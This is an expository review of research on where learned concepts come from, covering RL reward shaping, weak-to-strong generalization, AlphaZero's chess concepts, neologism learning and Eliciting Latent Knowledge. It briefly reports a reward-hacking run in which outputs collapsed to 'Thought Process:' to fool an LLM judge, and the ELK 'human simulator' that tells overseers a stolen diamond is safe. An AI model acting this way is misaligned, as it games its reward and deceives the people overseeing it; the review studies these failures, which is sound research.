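A more detailed reward can improve performance much more. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. They then had another language model give partial credit for five key steps of the reference solution, with larger rewards for later steps. The success rate rose to 92.2%, and some solutions combined steps in ways the reference did not.

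They found the same pattern when the task was to produce a particular film quotation. A small Qwen3 model produced it in about 0.5% of attempts. Rewarding exact matches raised this to 10%, and rewarding attempts for getting closer to the wording raised it to nearly 50%. With exact-match rewards alone, a model that never produces the target gets no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Partial credit lets it learn the behaviour in stages.

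Even with partial credit, the model never recovered the right answer to the AIME problem after Clay and colleagues first trained it to avoid that answer, although it relearned some of the steps. They also trained and tested on the same problem, so the 92.2% shows that the model learned to solve that problem, not that it became better at mathematics. Still, a model's pretraining does not set a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach it. But people supplied a worked solution in this experiment, and the relocation claim concerns training without such information.

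### What pretraining contributed

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about correctness. If R is the reward, C is whether the solution is right, X is the problem and H is the training so far, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

The reward therefore supplies 0 bits of information, so nearly all the useful information must already be in the model, as with random labels in a prompt. The OLMo-2 checkpoints had no post-training, so they are good evidence for the pretraining version of the relocation claim, provided mid-training counts as pretraining.

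What the Qwen result implies for the other two versions depends on which explanation of it is right. If the model had memorised MATH-500 together with its official solutions, people had literally supplied the supervision, and the applied-concept version holds for that benchmark. If reinforcement learning mainly made the model use Python more often, pretraining had supplied a way of working, which a model might also learn from computer-generated examples. The OLMo-2 results suggest that the kind of text matters, because the change followed mid-training that added only about 0.13% more tokens. But Mao and colleagues used existing checkpoints, so they could not vary the data to find out what caused the change.

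### From maths to values

The sharpening calculation isn't specific to maths, so a model trained on its own majority verdicts about right and wrong should also come to repeat its most common verdicts more consistently. But the evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

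Majority voting is also riskier for moral verdicts. In the example with eight answers, a wrong majority still left five rewards correct, because the wrong answers differed from one another. If the only options are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", every answer that disagrees with a wrong majority is right, so every reward is wrong.

For advice or conversation, voting may not work, because two good responses rarely match. Developers then use another model as the judge, often with a list of criteria, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. A better judge does not help if the criteria are wrong. One study trained a model on medical answers using a strong judge and a fixed list of criteria. Other judges, working without the list, rated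 the trained model below the model it started from on 78.4% of prompts.

Contested questions have no answer key. If a base model takes one side of a moral dispute in 60% of its answers, four rounds of the update in the first table raise that share to 96%. On the question about Maya's pencils, the same kind of shift improves accuracy whenever the majority answer is correct. But if people are divided about 60 to 40 on the moral dispute, the base model's answers reflected that split fairly, and the updated model's answers are nearly unanimous.

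## Weak supervision of models with little pretraining or no text

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, even though some of those labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues named this effect weak-to-strong generalization. It still depends on correct labels, because the weaker model was first trained on them. But the weaker model's accuracy can't explain why the strong model surpasses it, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. Researchers have tested this explanation with models that never read any text and with models saved early in pretraining.

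### Learning from a less capable teacher

Burns and colleagues used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned the large model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had the same pretraining data, but their pretraining compute varied by seven orders of magnitude.

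| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, up to about 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

A new term in the loss rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. On the language benchmarks, it raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

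Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong student already represents the task, so the teacher only has to elicit that representation. But the student could also learn the teacher's mistakes. For example, the model trained on the hurried teacher's labels accepted solutions such as B.

Which of these happens depends partly on how easily the student can predict the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that a student barely improved on a teacher it could imitate perfectly, but did much better than its labels when the same number of errors were placed at random. In a more extreme test, they made copying trivial by putting the teacher's label in the prompt. The share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

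This is a bad sign for human supervision. A model pretrained on human writing is good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, so it may copy a human supervisor's errors more readily than a large model copies a small model's.

### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because of pretraining leakage. One of their benchmarks consists of simple science questions, and the pretraining data very probably contained similar questions with answers, for example on forums. A future model might acquire an ability that no person has, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and its pretraining data would contain no examples of people using it. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit.

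The chess results show how much pretraining data can contribute. The data included records of games between players rated 1800 or higher, well above beginner level. Those players did not always find the best move, which the puzzles require, but their games still gave the models a lot of relevant practice. Some large models did better on the puzzles without fine-tuning than after training on a much weaker teacher's labels.

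That comparison also shows a limit of the performance gap recovered, which uses the teacher's accuracy as its baseline. A student that was already better than its teacher can recover much of the gap even if training on the teacher's labels had no effect or made it worse.

Text without labels also helped on the ChatGPT comparisons. When Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, without indicating which ones people had preferred, it recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. They point out that people or stronger models had written some of the responses, which may be a further source of leakage.

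### Students that learned from photographs

To avoid leakage, Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned without labels to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories such as breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle. They trained a linear probe on each DINO model's activations to predict these labels, and tested it on 10,000 other photographs. They measured the ceiling with probes trained on the correct labels.

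| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The stronger student gained more, 7.6 points, but this was a smaller share of the possible gain because its ceiling was 18.3 points above AlexNet. DINO produces similar activations for similar pictures, which probably explains both gains. If AlexNet mislabels a few pictures in a cluster it otherwise labels correctly, a linear probe will tend to predict the majority label for all of them.

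The gains are about the same size as those of large students on the language benchmarks, so an effect of this size doesn't require a model to have seen labelled examples in pretraining. But AlexNet had still learned the 1,000 categories from human labels, and the probe had no other source for them. People also took the photographs, usually with one main subject, and Lao's evidence suggests that DINO depends on this.

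The selection of the photographs matters most for the applied-concept version of the relocation claim. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each category and had people check the results. DINO's developers then trained it on those pictures without the labels. Someone had therefore already applied one of the 1,000 categories to every picture in DINO's training data. If the applied-concept version requires judgments recorded in the training data, such as captions or labels, this experiment counts against it for image categories. If choosing a picture because it shows a beagle also counts as applying the concept, the experiment is compatible with it.

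### Why good representations can be enough

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple rule for cases like this one, in which the student trains only a final layer on top of a fixed representation. The rule applies to numerical predictions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, so if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

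The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in space. The student can reach only certain points, and training moves it to the one nearest the teacher. If the truth is also within reach, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The proof requires the student's representation to be good enough for a simple final layer to produce the right answers, and the guarantee weakens when it isn't. Charikar and colleagues assume that pretraining supplies this representation, but the proof does not depend on what the pretraining data was.

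Their experiments, which agreed closely with the rule, included predicting the properties of molecules. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used the same kind of test with 150 small teachers. The strong model, MolBERT, was pretrained for 100 passes on a collection of molecules written as strings of symbols, with no prose. Chemists invented the notation and chose which molecules to record, so this is still human data in a broad sense. But a molecule's physical properties do not depend on anyone's opinion, so these results fit poorly with the idea that pretraining supplies human judgments.

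### From early checkpoints to late ones

If pretraining explains why student language models can surpass their teachers, a student with little pretraining should not do so. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models, and their teachers were models with about 1 billion parameters. Each student learned from a teacher's labels on 4,000 pairs of responses, in one task for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

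The pattern was similar for both models and both tasks. Students built on early checkpoints did worse than the teacher. With later checkpoints, accuracy rose past the teacher's and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues give Pythia's first 15 checkpoints as an example of the stage when students did worse. These cover less than 3% of training, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start.

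The test pairs themselves cannot have leaked into Pythia's pretraining data, because its developers used a corpus assembled in 2020, before either set of comparisons existed. The early failures are also unsurprising, because a "strong" model with 6.9 billion parameters that has barely begun training, although larger, may well understand less English than a finished model with 1 billion.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes for helpfulness and harmlessness at each checkpoint, using correct labels. They compared the probes' accuracy with the student's over the first 50 checkpoints, and made a similar comparison using the model's loss. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that each measure accounts for.

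| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. However, some correlation across checkpoints is almost guaranteed, because many things improve together early in training. Yao and colleagues also say they measured the student's accuracy with a linear layer on top of a frozen model. Such a student is a linear probe trained on the teacher's labels instead of correct ones, so its accuracy should rise with the original probe's.

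It is also unclear how far linear readability is a condition for weak supervision and how far it is a result. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole model on weak labels makes the right answer easier for a linear probe to read. On a subset of their language benchmarks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy before this fine-tuning and 78% after it. Linear readability is therefore partly a result of weak supervision.

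### How far the data points towards the concept

Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why pretraining helps. Each input is a point in a space with d dimensions. The points are spread equally in every direction except one, v, along which they vary more. The target concept depends on another direction, v*. The key quantity is

ρ = |v · v*|

where both directions have length 1. It measures how far the main direction in the pretraining data agrees with the target concept. If ρ is 1, the two lie along the same line, and if ρ is 0, they are at right angles. For a model that sorts responses by harmlessness, a high ρ would mean that harmlessness is close to the most prominent distinction in its pretraining data.

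Pretraining in this model uses PCA to find v, just as PCA also finds the most prominent direction in contrast pairs. PCA doesn't distinguish v from −v, so the teacher's labels supply the one bit needed to choose between them. The student then starts from that direction and learns from the labels step by step.

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction instead. With 200 dimensions, its agreement with the target is typically only about 0.07. Yao and colleagues consider concepts for which an agreement this small gives the student almost no information about which way to move. If the number of examples is proportional to d, this student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. A pretrained student also fails if ρ is too small, because PCA starts it too far from the target. If ρ is large enough and the labels are informative enough, the pretrained student moves towards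 the target until the teacher's errors prevent further progress.

Simulations in 200 dimensions showed this threshold, but they also show that a student may need little from the labels to surpass the teacher. The distance between the target and a direction with agreement c is √(2 − 2c). The teacher's agreement was 0.5, so its distance was 1. In one experiment, students started with agreements of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which correspond to distances of 1.34, 1.10, 0.77 and 0.45. The student that started at 0.1 never surpassed the teacher. Those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 were closer to the target than the teacher before they had seen any labels. In another experiment, a student with a ρ of 0.4 started farther from the target than the teacher and overtook it when the learning rate was suitable, so the labels can help a student surpass its teacher.

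This is close to a mathematical version of the relocation claim, in which pretraining supplies most of the answer and the teacher supplies a little. But the definition of ρ does not refer to people, so ρ, like the count in bits, does not show whether the useful information came from human judgment. The theorem also assumes that the concepts are hard to learn from a random start, so it does not prove that every concept requires pretraining.

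### What a later checkpoint adds

The checkpoint results support the pretraining version of the relocation claim for helpfulness and harmlessness. They cannot distinguish between the other two versions, because a model that trains for longer is trained on more text of every kind. A late Pythia checkpoint has been trained on more forum replies that call an answer useless or cruel, but also on more facts, such as which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and more ordinary prose from which to learn grammar and how to follow an argument.

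Any of these could help a student choose the more harmless of two responses, but only an effect of the forum replies would favour the applied-concept version. All of them increase at every training step, so researchers can't tell from the timing of the improvement which one caused it. They would need to compare models trained on different text, rather than models trained for different lengths of time.

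### Better than the teacher without pretraining

In some theoretical settings, students surpass their teachers without any pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second learns. The student has many more units than the teacher, and it surpasses the teacher if training on the teacher's labels stops early enough.

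Early stopping works because such a network learns simple patterns before complicated ones. If the target is simple and the teacher's errors are complicated, the student learns the target before it learns most of the errors. If it trains indefinitely, it ends up reproducing the teacher exactly. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how much the student can gain. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no lower. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of around 0.01. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's can fall only to about 0.81, so a very inaccurate teacher cannot produce a very accurate student.

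The student doesn't need to be larger than the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave teacher and student the same kind of linear model and the same training rule, with no early stopping. The student did better when there were enough teacher-labelled examples to convey the target but too few to convey the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a nonlinear student that starts from random weights and learns from a simpler teacher.

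Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that both kinds of explanation can hold. A student can outperform its teacher by correcting for the teacher's poorly chosen training settings, which requires no pretraining. But in one of their models, when the teacher's settings were already the best possible, only a student with sufficiently good features, such as those learned in pretraining, outperformed it.

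Surpassing a teacher therefore does not show that a student is drawing on pretraining. In the settings without pretraining, the useful information comes from the teacher's labels, which derive from correct ones, and the student filters out some of the errors. This works when the target is simpler for the network than the errors are. That is plausible for a smooth numerical function, but helpfulness is not a simple function of the tokens in a response. The first Pythia checkpoint provides a rough test because its developers saved it before training, so its weights are random. With a linear layer on top, it is a very large network of random features, and it was among the early checkpoints that failed to surpass the teacher.

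## AlphaZero: chess concepts learned without human games

DINO and MolBERT still trained on photographs and molecular records that people had made and selected. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without text or human games, using only the rules and the results of games it played against itself. Researchers have since found familiar chess concepts in its network and used less familiar ones to teach grandmasters.

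### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result. The network starts with random weights and improves by repeating four steps:

1. The search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much.
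2. It returns a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because the search looks further ahead.
3. The program plays both sides of a game using π, then scores the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves v towards z and p towards π, by lowering the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large weights.

People supplied the rules, the scoring, the format for representing the board and moves, and the general settings for search and training. They also chose the aim of the game. In a variant where players win by losing all their pieces, the same program would have to learn very different values. But the rules contain no piece values, opening theory or advice on defending a king. The results of the games add no further human information, because a program can work out each result from the moves and the rules.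 Self-play contributes a great deal of computation, with 5,000 specialised chips used to generate the games.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. During training, AlphaZero also discovered and often played each of the 12 most common openings in an online database of human games.

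### Human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the network. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, whose developers had written formulas for qualities such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own.

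For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations of each of the network's 20 layers, at many points during training. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, although AlphaZero had never trained on human games. A penalty limited each probe to a small fraction of the 16,384 activations in a layer. The researchers ran the same test on the raw board and on the untrained network. A network can't add information that is missing from the board, but it can make the information on the board easier for a linear probe to read. For many concepts, probe accuracy was low at first and rose sharply after about 32,000 training steps.

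In an earlier, longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that the probe for Stockfish's overall score had an R² above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. They also checked which concepts could predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result, v.

| Training steps | Development |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space begin to predict v |
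| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict v, and matter much more from 32,000 |
| 25,000–60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approach those that people use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions before seeing these measurements. He thought the version after 16,000 training steps valued material incorrectly, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

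Unlike human players, however, AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves over time. Before 1800, recorded players almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and their first moves carried only 0.33 bits of information. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 bits, which means that all 20 first moves were equally likely, to 2.86. Its preferences also differed between training runs. In one common opening, two runs chose a particular reply about 90% of the time and two others chose it less than 8% of the time. Experts consider that reply about as good as the main alternative. The concepts developed much more consistently, as one would expect if concepts such as king safety emerge because they help to win, while the choice between equally good moves is arbitrary.

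Probes did poorly on several human concepts about pawns, and Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the later layers as AlphaZero grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different chess model. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

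These results are strong evidence against the human-data version of the relocation claim as an account of where concepts come from, because they show that a network can develop something close to king safety or mobility without any examples of people applying them. They are weaker evidence about label-free methods, because McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on labels computed with Stockfish's formulas. They also tried a label-free technique that breaks activations down into recurring patterns. Some of these patterns were interpretable, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The researchers also acknowledge that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept.

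### Finding concepts that people may not have

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could learn something new from the network. Several of them took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2023). They needed a way to find a concept without an example of it.

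They got their evidence from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play, or sequence of moves, and rejects others as worse. If a concept explains that preference, the positions in the preferred line should contain more of it. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a non-zero vector v (a list of numbers, unrelated to the estimate v above) with

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

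where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. They also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off later, which narrowed the possibilities further.

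To favour advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions in which the vector fitted AlphaZero's plan. They chose as the student the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on the final version's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved faster with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, fifty passes through a small set of examples achieved what would have taken up to 250,000 steps of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

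The second filter measured novelty. The researchers found the main directions along which activations vary in grandmasters' games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this score was positive however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than the human games in the sample, but it does not prove that no player has thought of the concept.

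One surviving concept appears in a position where White can develop a bishop. A grandmaster chose the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king and, in one continuation, let White sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight, which would lose without the weakness. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster found the combined idea "not natural".

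### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts through puzzles. The players first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

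| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the first accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers and the fourth for only one. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

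Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole numbers of puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls with an average of 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, which is still encouraging but far less decisive.

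The more serious problem is that the grandmaster study had no control group. The test of student networks included a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible because they already search for such moves. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The researchers fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

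The test was possible because a win in chess can be checked. AlphaZero learned its preferences from the results of finished games, and its record against Stockfish is good evidence that those preferences are sound. The researchers could therefore treat its moves as correct answers without being able to say what the concept was. The check on any single puzzle was still indirect, because the grandmasters had to match AlphaZero's move and did not play the position out to a win. In the poem test, by contrast, nothing about the poems could establish that mentioning the sun was better.

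### New words for machine concepts

Puzzles also let Schut and colleagues avoid describing the concepts in words. They point out that describing a new concept in existing words will make it resemble old ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing such terms, both to teach human concepts to machines and to learn machine concepts.

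Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained language model from Google. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In one experiment, each training example paired a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer" with a single-sentence response.

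Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. On new questions, the new word closed 98% of that gap. The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they replaced the new word with "lack" in the prompt, Gemma's answers averaged 15.8 sentences, which closes 65% of the gap. "Lack" also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

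Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because few people would take a "lack answer" to mean a short one. Not every odd word in that position shortens the answer, since "record", which Gemma suggested as a synonym in a more systematic version of the test, had no effect.

Longer descriptions worked better than single synonyms. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each new word, and a Gemini model turned the answers into an instruction. Across seven concepts, these instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words and 39% for the best synonyms. However, Gemma's answers sometimes displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. For the concept of using the word "like" frequently, the researchers suspect that Gemini based its instruction on the repeated word instead of Gemma's explanation.

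People chose the concept for each new word and defined it through examples, rather than naming concepts that the researchers had discovered inside Gemma. Most were ordinary concepts such as brevity, flattery or refusal. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", meaning that Gemini assigned the response a higher probability than a reference answer, which people can define but would struggle to recognise by reading. Five examples in the prompt produced such responses 28% of the time, and a trained word raised this to 67%.

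*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) extends the technique by training a new word to stand for an unwanted trait, using the word as the system prompt during later fine-tuning, and removing it before deployment. The concept still comes from the researchers, who choose the trait in advance.

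## Concepts that humans never wrote about

Hewitt and colleagues could train a new word because they already had the concept and could collect examples of it. A model that surpassed people might use concepts for which nobody has a word, a definition or examples. If human text supplies the supervision in label-free methods, those methods might fail on such concepts. A concept can be absent from human writing in several ways, and the likelihood of failure depends on what is missing.

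### Five cases

A pointer here is any information that picks out one concept from all those a model could apply.

| Kind of concept | Example | Could a label-free method find it? | Pointer it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, but applied to a new case | Whether it is lying to let an AI copy of your voice phone a friend | Probably | The name |
| Unnamed, but definable from named concepts | A promise that someone can keep only by breaking another promise | Probably, given the definition | The definition |
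| A pattern in human records that nobody has noticed | The link between bloggers' vocabulary and gender, before researchers counted words | Yes, if it helps to predict something people do name | The name of what it predicts |
| Learned by acting or from data other than text, with no words attached | AlphaZero's idea of provoking a pawn move before settling its bishop | Only in a model that has learned it | Examples, or the outcome it helps to achieve |
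| A preference that nothing in the data reveals | One reader's liking for poems that mention the sun | No | Information from that person |

The promise example looks easy only because the table states the definition. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts allows 499,500 combinations of two and about 166 million of three. If all are equally likely, specifying one takes about 19 bits for a pair and 27 for a triple. A model may be able to apply any of these combinations on request, but there is no particular reason a search for coherent labels would find the one a developer would value.

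### Sexual harassment before it had a name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her against her will. The stress made her ill, and she left after failing to get a transfer. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not find words for what had happened, so she gave "personal" reasons, and the state turned her down. In 1975 she met with other women, and when they compared experiences, they found that nearly all of them had a similar story. They considered several names for it before choosing "sexual harassment". Until then, society had lacked a concept that Wood needed to explain her own experience, partly because women had too little influence on shared concepts. Fricker calls this kind of gap a hermeneutical injustice.

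Suppose a developer trains a base model only on text from before 1970. That text would include some accounts of such experiences in novels, letters and legal complaints. The developer then runs ICM on descriptions of four incidents. The table shows three ways to label them.

| Incident | Is it about romance or sex? | Is a superior misusing power? | Is it sexual harassment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor keeps touching an employee, who resigns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
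| Two colleagues flirt, and both enjoy it | Yes | No | No |
| A foreman shouts at everyone on his shift | No | Yes | No |
| A manager offers a promotion in return for a date | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three columns could score well for coherence, since a model that has the concept behind a column can predict each label in it from the others. But only the first two match distinctions that people had often written about, so the search would probably return one of those, just as label-free methods sorted political statements by party rather than accuracy. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, the harassment column would have a low ρ.

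In these four cases, harassment is the combination of the other two concepts. That is only roughly true in general, because a colleague of equal rank can harass someone too. If most people who wrote the older text would have regarded the professor's conduct as a private matter, the model may also answer "No" to the question about misusing power, which would make the combination give the wrong answer. So besides lacking a phrase for harassment, these writers might have applied the concepts they did have too narrowly.

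A definition would probably help a lot. Someone could ask the same model whether each incident involves unwanted sexual attention that makes it harder for a person to do their job. Every word in that question was familiar in 1970, and the model would have read about offices, unwanted advances and resignations. The developer could instead gather many accounts like Wood's and mix them with ordinary scenes from work, which would make the distinction between the two more prominent. But whoever chose the accounts would then have supplied the pointer, much as the women did when they compared their experiences.

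These are predictions rather than results. If the model applied the definition correctly, that would be evidence against the applied-concept version of the relocation claim for this concept, because nobody had yet sorted incidents under it. Defenders of that version could reply that earlier authors had condemned individual incidents, which may be enough. The human-data version would be unaffected.

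### Why familiar concepts have an advantage

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general reason to expect this bias in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, however, those first examined after t will be blue, and the evidence so far supports this prediction as well as it supports the prediction that they will be green. Goodman argued that we predict green because "green" is entrenched: people have often used it, or words that pick out the same things, to make predictions that turned out well enough to keep.

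A base model's prior resembles a record of what Goodman called entrenchment, because the model gives higher probability to labels that follow distinctions its training text used often. Goodman thought all inductive reasoning works this way, so we should expect label-free methods to do the same. This would also make them conservative, because a search using a model trained on text from 1970 would favour the categories of 1970.

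Goodman did allow for new predicates. A new predicate can inherit entrenchment from related terms, and it is rejected only when it conflicts with a better-entrenched rival. "Harassment" was already an old word for repeated annoyance or attack, so "sexual harassment" could inherit some entrenchment from it. AlphaZero is a more serious counterexample to the pessimistic conclusion, since it developed something like king safety with no record of past use. But AlphaZero could use the results of its games to eliminate bad concepts, while a search for coherent labels has only the model's own predictions.

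### The human simulator

Another pessimistic argument is that even if a model represents the truth internally, people may be unable to extract it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that predates the 2023 experiments of the same name. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, uses camera footage and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the footage looks normal. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge.

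Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better. The reporters differ only when a thief fools the camera, in which case the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

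Label-free methods do not train on people's answers, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. But a language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens to predict what people will say. The concept "what a person would say is true" is therefore likely to be prominent in its activations, and is consistent enough to pass most coherence tests.

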